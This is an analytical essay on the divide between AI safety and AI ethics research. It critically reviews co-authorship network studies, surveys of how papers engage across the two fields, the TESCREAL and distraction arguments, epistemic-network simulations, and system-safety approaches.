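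This claim is easier to defend than Kasirzadeh's because it requires only some increase in existing dangers, not a threshold or an irreversible decline. It is also less useful as a guide, because almost anything that makes governments weaker or more hostile is a risk factor to some degree. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe plausible causal pathways but don't estimate how much each one matters.

The most practical reason for joint work is that safeguards the two fields design separately can interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research that found methods for reducing toxic language in a model's output can bias the model against marginalised groups. They also cite a mathematical proof that it is harder to make a learning method both private and robust to corrupted data than to achieve either alone. An engineer who fixes one problem without knowing about the other may make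 the other worse. Researchers can check for this today without agreeing about extinction or superintelligence.

Roytburg and Miller add that each field has tools the other could use. AI safety researchers have developed ways to examine how a model works internally that could help people in AI ethics who audit algorithms for bias. AI ethics researchers have experience involving the people a system affects in its design. Safety researchers who want AI to follow human values could use that experience to find out what those values are.

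Proposals to connect the fields predate the public dispute of 2023. At first, people usually described the division as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for links between the two in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), and Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone criticised the distinction itself in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). The labels now fit poorly because, as Bristow and colleagues note, bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI may cause serious harm within a decade.

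### Who writes with whom

These proposals all assume that the fields are far apart. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance by looking at who writes papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 phrases typical of AI safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of AI ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial on labelled papers, the search caught most of the relevant ones but also let through about half of the irrelevant ones. They therefore used a language model to reject papers that were mainly about something else, based on their titles and abstracts. The model's decisions matched those of each of two human readers on more than 90% of 120 test cases. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

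They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it had phrases from only one list, and as mixed if it had phrases from both. They classified authors the same way, using all of an author's papers. For the network, they kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

The study's best-known result is a homophily of 83.1 per cent, meaning that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. This is higher than the figure for either field, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, because a tie between the fields counts once in the total but lowers the figure for both. The three percentages fit a network in which, of every 100 ties, about 47 are within safety, 36 are within ethics and 17 are between the two, so 83 stay inside a field. Safety researchers take part in 64 of the 100 ties, and 47 of those 64, or roughly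 73.5 per cent, are within safety.

The study found that 83 per cent of co-author ties stay within one field, compared with the roughly 51 per cent expected if people in groups of this size chose co-authors without regard to field. The gap suggests a deep division, but part of it comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller label authors by their papers, so a shared paper affects the labels of everyone who wrote it. A pure safety author can never have written with a pure ethics author, because their joint paper would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics.

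The mixed authors, who have used the vocabulary of both safety and ethics, must therefore supply all the ties between the fields. They make up 51 per cent of the authors in the network, and the 83.1 per cent figure makes sense only if Roytburg and Miller assigned at least some of them to one field or the other. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that over four-fifths of collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

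The share of researchers who work on both subjects is probably well below half, but these data can't show how far below. One phrase from the other list is enough to class an author as mixed, so someone with ten papers on hostile inputs and a passing reference to misinformation would qualify.

When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, homophily fell to 71.2 per cent overall and 46.5 per cent for safety papers, so more than half of the links from safety papers led outside safety. They attribute this to a small number of people who write in both fields and so connect many papers.

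To measure how much the network depends on such people, they found the shortest chain of co-authors between every safety author and every ethics author, and recorded who was on it. They then repeated the measurement on two kinds of randomised network (null models). In one, they kept all the ties but shuffled the field labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of ties but changed who the ties were with.

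| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-field paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Cross-field paths through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The same top 5% measure after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |
| Cross-field pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% | Not given |

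The top 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the paths between safety and ethics, largely because most networks of scientists have a few very well-connected members, and most routes between any two groups run through them. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, the top 1 per cent still lie on 52.9 per cent of the paths. The division between the two fields therefore accounts for about 5 percentage points at most, and the 58 per cent figure does not by itself show that a few dozen people hold the fields together.

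Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields extremely fragile, because the share carried by the top 1 per cent of authors drops to zero when they remove the 100 best-connected authors. It drops to zero in both null models too. The top 1 per cent is only about 46 of the 4,564 authors, so removing 100 probably removes them all. The top 5 per cent are a better test. Removing 200 authors lowers their share by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. The real network is therefore slightly less fragile than the random ones, which is the opposite of what they claim.

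The result for distance is stronger. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of cross-field pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. That is about a fifth fewer, although labelling authors by their papers again exaggerates the gap somewhat. Within ethics, only 15.0 per cent of pairs are connected at the same distance, compared with 23.6 per cent within safety. A typical ethics researcher is therefore more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics. Part of the apparent distance between the fields arises because ethics researchers are loosely connected to each other.

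The network also includes only formal collaboration at conferences. It doesn't capture researchers reading and citing each other's work or arguing on web forums.

### What the papers discuss

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what AI safety and AI ethics papers say about each other's field rather than who wrote them. Of the 3,555 papers they gathered, 1,775 came from the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the other 1,780 from an earlier collection of journal and conference papers and from the websites of 35 research groups and individual researchers.

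They distinguish four modes of engagement. In radical confrontation, researchers try to discredit the other side, which can expose assumptions that deserve attack but can also lead to accusations of bad faith. In disengagement, researchers decline to discuss the disagreement, which avoids a quarrel but leaves stereotypes untouched. In compartmentalised coexistence, they share venues but divide the work, with one group responsible for fairness and the other for alignment, so problems that belong to both may go unstudied. In critical bridging, they work on shared problems and are open about where they disagree.

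In the October 2026 revision of the study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna read each paper and score it from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, from 1 for a paper that never mentions the other field to 4 for one mainly about the relationship between the fields. Integration measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. Under the strict instructions, a paper on the fairness of an alignment method would not count as engaged unless it discussed AI safety as a field. They left out 19 papers because they could not obtain the full text.

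| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored the 172 papers it had first placed in the three rare modes and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is moderate at best. Where their score differed from the model's, they read its explanation and changed their score if it persuaded them. Kappa then rose to 0.68 for engagement and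 0.62 for integration.

The human judges had read the model's reasons by the time of the later figures, so the earlier figures are a better guide to how often an independent reader would reach the same score. The count of 59 bridging papers is also uncertain because the disengaged group is so much larger. If the model misplaced just 2 per cent of the disengaged papers, that would be about 67 papers, more than the whole bridging group, and a sample of 100 could easily miss most of these errors.

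Errors of that size would not change the conclusion that bridging is rare. The word "disengagement" is the larger problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't detect a refusal. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and many have no reason to. For example, a researcher who leaves justice out of a paper on classifying blurry photographs more reliably is not refusing to discuss it. The 95.4 per cent figure shows how seldom researchers write about the relationship between the fields, but it is weak evidence of hostility or indifference.

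The two fields also engage with each other differently. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from AI ethics. One argument in these papers is that fears of losing control of AI presume that the systems work, when many deployed systems don't. Of the 59 bridging papers, 38 came from AI safety. Safety papers mention the other field more often, which may partly explain their larger share. Among papers that mention the other field, bridging is about equally common, at 4.8 per cent for ethics and 5.4 per cent for safety, but confrontation is far more common in ethics, at 5.5 per cent against 0.9. The safety papers also include work from policy institutes, whose staff may have more reason to discuss both fields than someone submitting a technical paper to a conference.

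When researchers engage with the other field, they mostly discuss values. About 31 per cent of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers deals with robustness to hostile inputs, a topic of 20 per cent of the disengaged papers. So the fields hardly engage with each other on technical safeguards, even though the practical case for joint work is that these safeguards can interfere with one another.

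The two fields overlap even less on the safety of many AI systems taken together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a second language model to sort the contents of the 163 papers in the three rare modes into 15 themes, without checking the result against independent human judgement. The rarest theme, found in only six papers, covers collusion between AI systems, failures that several systems share, and failures of coordination. The twenty hospitals that buy the same triage model are an example of this problem, and both fields have reasons to study it. Safety researchers have warned that making each AI agent safe won't guarantee a good outcome when many of them interact, and ethics researchers have warned that agents built from the same components could all fail in the same way. More work on the subject may exist among the 3,373 disengaged papers, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not sort into these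 themes. Competition between developers, a different kind of structural problem, is more common, appearing in roughly one in seven of the 163 papers.

The fields show some signs of growing closer. The wording of titles and abstracts has become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools, which tend to make all scientific prose sound the same, may be part of the reason.

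Half the authors in the network can be mixed even though 95 per cent of the literature is disengaged, because a person can publish on fairness one year and on adversarial inputs the next without writing about how the two subjects are related. Both studies are consistent with researchers often moving between topics but rarely discussing the connections between them.

### Views that fit neither camp

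Bristow and colleagues consider the two camps a caricature. They list many questions on which people who study AI disagree, including whether AI will soon be able to do most paid work, whether open-source models are dangerous, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and how much control society has over where technology goes. People's answers may correlate with their camp, but someone might expect very powerful AI within a few years and still think that talk of extinction mainly serves the companies building it. Some groups fit neither label, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators, and the "effective accelerationists" who want AI to advance faster.

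Bristow and colleagues worry that the two-camp picture could become true because people believe it. Political scientists call it ideological sorting when people's opinions on separate questions line up into opposing blocs, and they regard it as a warning sign of destructive conflict. A highly sorted community has few "surprising validators", people who are trusted by their own side and publicly agree with the other side on some point. Bristow and colleagues would like more of them, such as ethics researchers who acknowledge that some recent advances in AI are real, and safety researchers who criticise colleagues for dismissing discrimination.

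Their objection weakens both measurements. Roytburg and Miller had to place phrases on one list or the other before measuring the distance between the lists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that they adopted a two-way division to keep the data manageable, and they excluded work that presents itself as sociotechnical AI safety because the term's meaning is still unclear. Such work is among the most likely to bridge the two fields, which is another reason their count of 59 may be too low.

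Still, collaboration can split along field lines even when opinions do not. Two people may agree on most questions about AI and never meet, because one goes to FAccT and the other posts on a safety forum. Bristow and colleagues believe that those who reject bridging the fields are a minority, but they did not survey anyone's opinions. Some who reject it have serious arguments.

Bristow and colleagues also suggest that researchers who disagree should work together to identify the factual questions that divide them and test those empirically. One such question could be whether attention to existential risk diverts attention and money from present harms, a charge that did much to embitter the 2023 dispute. Another, which follows from Kasirzadeh's argument, is whether institutions weakened by AI recover more slowly from later shocks.

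Neither of those questions belongs to AI ethics or AI safety alone, and political scientists and economists have more experience with both questions. The two studies provide almost no information about collaboration with these social scientists. An economist who writes with a safety researcher in an economics journal would not appear in Roytburg and Miller's network, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scores do not cover a third field.

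## The case for keeping the fields apart

Some AI ethics researchers see AI safety as part of what has gone wrong with AI, so they have little reason to write papers with the people they criticise. The best-known version of this view comes from Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), they blame an ideology for the fact that so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do almost any mental task a person can. They think many of the people who fear AGI share this ideology with the people building it.

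### The objection to AI safety's ideology

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of the first four look forward to technology that will remake human beings, exceed their intelligence or carry them into space. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning well. Gebru and Torres trace all seven to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, whose supporters ranked people by supposed intelligence. They argue that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability.

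Silva (2026) explains in *Whose Safety?* that, on this account, a technology powerful enough to create a paradise could also destroy humanity, and that this danger becomes a reason to build it before somebody else does. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". An ethics scholar who accepts this may worry that joint papers would make the project look respectable. *AI Safety* (2024) also warns that racist predictive policing and algorithms that keep gig workers' pay low could continue under the label of "safe AI".

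The history is weak evidence about whether AI could escape human control. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were eugenicists who built much of modern statistics, and researchers in AI ethics use those statistics to measure discrimination. The objectionable ideas are also less distinctive than the TESCREAL acronym suggests. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* points out that the repellent thought experiments that Torres holds against effective altruists are common throughout analytic moral philosophy. Other critics, whose replies Bristow and colleagues collect, say that the acronym combines distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Still, a field's history can affect whose injuries its members notice, and it gives people from groups that eugenicists targeted an understandable reason to distrust the field.

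Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. A hospital can test a triage model on patients' records because it knows what the model is for. Nobody can list every use of a system meant to do everything, so nobody can test it for all of them. Many AI safety researchers would accept most of this, since the difficulty of checking very general systems is one of their main subjects. But they would mostly conclude that somebody has to study such systems while companies are building them, whereas Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should not build them.

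### The distraction argument

A more common complaint is that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI is already hurting. Remarks by prominent figures have encouraged this complaint. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva quotes him alongside Geoffrey Hinton, who called replacement by a more intelligent machine a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. These remarks show how two influential people rank the risks, but not that talk of extinction has diverted money or attention.

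Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so at least one of them has a stake in the answer. Their version has two premises:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - hype and investment increase;
   - technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy and argue for self-regulation;
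   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

If both premises are true, it follows that the discussion distracts from those harms. On investment, Swoboda and colleagues agree that the timing fits, since funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think it more likely that ChatGPT both attracted the money and made people worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. On the second effect, they note that the executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction signed alongside academics, politicians and others who did not share the companies' interests.

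The other two effects are easier to believe, at least of some companies and politicians. The second premise is the weaker part of the argument. Existential risk distracts from present harms only if those harms would otherwise have received more attention, and all four effects could occur without that being true. A critic could fill the gap by adding that attention and money are limited and that existential risk takes its share from present harms. Attention and money are obviously limited, but the attention could come from subjects unrelated to AI, or worry about one danger of a technology could make people more alert to its others.

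Even a sound version would not show that the attention is misplaced. Most people would accept diverting some money to reduce a 10 per cent chance of extinction, but diverting any would be a waste if the chance were practically zero. People who disagree about the size of the risk will therefore keep disagreeing about how much diversion is too much.

### Survey experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this distraction effect occurs in public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

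The experiment had four groups of participants. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for every topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

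As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms mostly did not fall, though they should have if the headlines also distracted people from those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
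|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value measures how easily chance could produce a change of that size, and the adjusted version allows for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. The only fall was in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, and it just missed the usual 0.05 threshold. It did not recur in the larger third study, though that study's figures are compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points. Participants in every group of the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

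Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger nine out of ten, so the ratings didn't force them to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, sign a petition or say which policies they supported, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but the article's main results cover only the ratings. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", which is more careful than the article's title.

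Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that talk of extinction from AI holds public attention poorly and has not produced sustained mobilisation. They argue that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Laws, money and research papers

The distraction argument is mostly about people who write laws, award grants and choose research topics, and a survey of the public can't show what they do. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) asserts that extreme visions of the future redirect "attention and resources". To establish this, researchers would have to compare what governments and funders did with what they would have done without those visions, and nobody has a reliable comparison.

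The policy record is mixed. In October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held a few days after Biden's order, fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth was about harm to society. The organisers said that existing international processes were better suited to problems such as bias, which is a reasonable division of labour if those processes are making progress.

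Companies' own rules are also fairly consistent with the claim that worry about extinction draws attention away from harms such as discrimination. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds at which they must add safeguards. Silva reports that these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no threshold for racial discrimination. But NVIDIA's has a category for "unlawful discrimination at scale" that leads to review by an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's also covers discriminatory outcomes. The omission matters because a framework influences which tests people build. But it isn't clear that companies would have set thresholds for discrimination if nobody had worried about extinction.

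Effects on funding are harder to trace. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made new grants to AI ethics organisations in 2023, so these organisations' funding did not collapse immediately, but it may have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have.

The best numbers come from Silva, who used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 research papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, or from about 35 papers a year to about 1,290, and overtook ethics papers. The three ethics conferences in the sample also grew, from 138 papers in 2020 to 459 in 2025, and their share of all papers rose from 2.0 to 2.3 per cent. The figures show no sign of safety displacing these conferences, although the conferences don't publish all ethics research and might have grown faster without the competition.

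Silva mainly objects to what the safety papers leave out. Only 11 per cent mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none name Black communities. Silva interprets this through the cultural theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought presents the white, bourgeois man as humanity in general. On this reading, safety researchers claim to protect humanity but have already decided whose injuries count as catastrophes.

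Part of the gap follows from the method. Each paper could go into only one category, and the definition of ethics covered discrimination while that of safety covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper mainly about racial harm would therefore usually count as ethics, whoever wrote it. The definitions don't explain why so few safety papers mention race even in passing, although abstracts are short and may omit such mentions. Silva argues that safety is impossible while anti-Blackness goes unaddressed. This is a demand that AI safety change, and Silva does not conclude that the fields should stay apart.

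### The fear of dilution

Some people in AI safety have the reverse worry. They compare work on algorithmic harms alone to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*, according to Bristow and colleagues. They argue against a wider remit because few people work on preventing an irreversible catastrophe. If their institutions also become responsible for bias, copyright and misinformation, those subjects will bring more immediate complaints and quicker results, and work on catastrophe could shrink without anyone deciding that it should.

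Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that the field should judge every project on its merits. This doesn't fully address the worry, because an institution could accept the principle and still let urgent complaints take up its staff's time. Dilution probably depends on whether new duties come with new staff. Silva's counts show no sign of it in published research so far, since papers on safety, narrowly defined, multiplied while many people were calling for a broader field. The counts don't cover work inside companies or government institutes.

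The second part of the dilution argument is that demands such as "be fair" are too vague to build into a system. The triage model shows why an engineer might say this. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients in one group are urgent cases, and 20 of 100 in another. The model correctly flags 80 per cent of the urgent patients in each group and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, so its error rates are the same for both groups. In the first group it flags 45 patients, 40 of them correctly, so a flag is right 89 per cent of the time. In the second it flags 24 patients, 16 of them correctly, so a flag is right 67 per cent of the time. Someone could call the model fair because the error rates match, or unfair because a flag is less reliable in the second group. When the proportion of urgent patients differs between groups, an imperfect model can't satisfy both standards.

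The engineer is right that "fair" is not yet a specification. But each of the two standards is precise enough to build in, and ethicists and patients could help decide which one matters more. AI safety has the same difficulty with its central word, "alignment", so vagueness is a poor reason for its researchers to avoid ethicists in particular. Bristow and colleagues point out that "alignment" could mean fitting an AI system to people's goals, interests or preferences, which can conflict, and that combining many people's preferences into one collective interest raises mathematical problems.

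Staying apart wouldn't protect either side's budget either. Separate fields can compete for the same grants and the same hour of a minister's time.

### Separate groups and better answers

Philosophers of science have an argument for separation that doesn't depend on either field being right. If everyone shares their results, everyone may give up on a good idea at the same time. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations, based on a model from economics, to show how this could happen.

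In a hypothetical case, ten doctors choose between two drugs. They know that the old drug cures 50 per cent of patients. The new one cures 50.1 per cent, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9. Each starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she prefers. She then sees her own results and those of the doctors she is connected to, and revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A doctor who uses the old drug produces no information about the new one.

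The new drug cures 501 patients in 1,000 on average, but chance typically moves the number by about 16 in either direction, so in almost half of all trials it cures fewer than 500. If all ten doctors see all the results, everyone may go back to the old drug after an unlucky run. Nobody then collects more evidence about the new drug, so the mistake is permanent. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from her two neighbours, an unlucky run reaches fewer of them at once. Somebody is more likely to persist with the new drug, and the others may return to it after seeing her later results. Doctors in a ring therefore take longer to agree, but they settle on the better drug more often.

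*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a much wider range of parameter values, running each version at least 10,000 times. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new drug cured 51 per cent of patients, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. Adding doctors also reduced the advantage. With 100 doctors and the original cure rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

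Less communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, each round brings little data, and the rival theories are almost equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues add that even then other remedies are better, such as having some researchers stubbornly keep testing an unpopular theory, or requiring stronger evidence before anyone abandons one. Both preserve disagreement without hiding good data. In a 2016 preprint, they had gone further, calling reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation".

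In his review *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that the benefit of limiting contact depends on how hard the problem is. He cites experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when their members knew less about each other's attempts. He also warns that limiting contact delays agreement, and that some ways of preserving variety are especially likely to polarise a community.

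Parts of AI research resemble the hard cases. Evidence about whether future systems will escape control is scarce and ambiguous, and relatively few people produce it. But Zollman's doctors are all trying to answer the same question and agree on what counts as a cure. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics often study different questions, so separating the fields doesn't preserve competing answers to the same question. Separation may still help researchers in each field pursue questions the other would neglect. Ethics researchers documented racial disparities in face analysis and in a health-care algorithm with methods that safety researchers seldom use, and they didn't need a joint programme to do it.

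The model also doesn't support complete separation. Evidence can eventually reach everyone in a ring, but a group with no outside contacts could settle on a mistake and never hear the evidence against it. Connections become more valuable if some participants are trying to push a particular conclusion. Rosenstock and colleagues cite simulations by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which well-connected communities resisted such biased members better than sparsely connected ones. AI companies publish much of the research on their own products, so both fields have reason to share their assessments of that research.

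## The case for rebuilding AI safety on social science

Some critics think AI safety should be rebuilt on social science, rather than kept separate from it or joined to it as an equal partner. They think the field should start with the people and institutions that will build and use a model, instead of with the inside of the model. Social scientists would then help decide what counts as a safety problem, instead of being brought in after engineers have chosen one.

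### Who sets the questions

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made a more modest invitation to social scientists from within AI safety. It discussed debate, a technique in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a person picks the winner. Debate works only if people can judge arguments about questions they couldn't answer alone. AI systems of the time argued too poorly to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would play the debaters as well as the judge, and they wanted social scientists to help design them. Engineers had already chosen the technique, and social scientists would help find out whether people could judge well enough for it to work.

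The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, wanted to reconsider which questions AI safety should address. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, they noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They called the technical agenda inadequate and wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI.

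The word "only" is too strong. An engineer who stops a model from giving instructions for a nerve agent has limited a danger without drawing on sociology. Lazar has also put the point less starkly. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports that he told a meeting at Stanford that the best hope lay in combining deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

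Andrew Critch, who works on existential risk from AI, also argues that the safety of any technical advance depends on who receives it. A method that makes a model obey its user also makes it obey a user who wants help building something more dangerous. Tools for understanding a model's internal workings help its developers improve it, which may speed up a race between companies. Critch therefore thinks researchers can't tell whether a technical project will help people until they have some understanding of who will use the results and how.

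Researchers who think disobedient AI is much more dangerous than obedient AI can reply that work on obedience helps on average, even if some people misuse it, so they don't need to forecast its uses in detail. This is reasonable, but it still relies on a rough social model of how companies, governments and criminals will behave.

In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues take a position between that of Irving and Askell and that of Lazar and Nelson. Their fifteen proposals include studying AI accidents in their social setting, supporting whistleblowers, and finding out which forms of public deliberation lead to robust agreement. Most of the proposals extend work that AI safety researchers already do, so the field would keep its existing questions and add new ones.

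### System safety

The most developed method for starting with the whole system comes from engineering. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, studies accidents in aircraft and other machines that depend on software. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

The hospitals' triage model shows why. Leveson would begin with a hazard, meaning a state of the system that leads to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. The hazard might be an urgent patient whom nobody checks for two hours. The hospital may be safe even with a mediocre model if a nurse reassesses everyone in the waiting room every twenty minutes. But if managers cut those checks because the model is nearly perfect, its rare errors become deadly.

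Dobbe's examples come from real accidents. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla at first stressed that neither the software nor the driver had detected the white trailer against a bright sky. American investigators also blamed the design, which let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against. A better camera would have addressed only part of the problem. Dobbe suggests limiting the vision system to situations where its errors can't create a hazard.

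He also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly based on automated risk scores. Many fell deeply into debt, and some lost their homes. In system safety, whoever controls a process needs feedback, a way to act, a goal that includes safety limits, and an accurate picture of the process. Dobbe argues that the picture behind the Dutch system left out the effects of a false accusation on a family. If its designers had included these effects, they could have ruled out penalties that a family had no proper chance to contest.

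In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies the same argument to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, to which 96 experts contributed. The report recommends system safety approaches, but he complains that its executive summary omits them and that the report deals mainly with technical fixes. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because safety is a property of a whole system in use, not of a model that people might use for anything.

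That conclusion exposes a weakness in his own method. Shalaleh Rismani, who adapts one of Leveson's techniques to machine learning, discussed its limits at the Stanford meeting. Valenzuela and Harding report that the technique assumes the analysts have some control over the system and already know which losses they care about. It may miss other losses, and it works poorly for chatbots, which accept almost any input. System safety is therefore a good basis for the hospitals' triage model but a much less certain one for a general-purpose model that millions of strangers use. It is also still a form of engineering in which the analysts decide where the system ends and which harms count, even though it takes in management, law and politics.

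### The proxy theorem

A mathematical result from AI safety has become an argument for involving more people in those decisions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about and wants more of. Resources are limited, so she can't have unlimited amounts of everything. She can tell a robot about only some of the attributes, and it then changes the world to raise a score, called the proxy, based on those alone.

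Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100, which represents limited attention and space. The designers find well-being and diversity hard to measure, so they use revenue plus engagement as the proxy. The table works through the paper's formulas from an invented starting point, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

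| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
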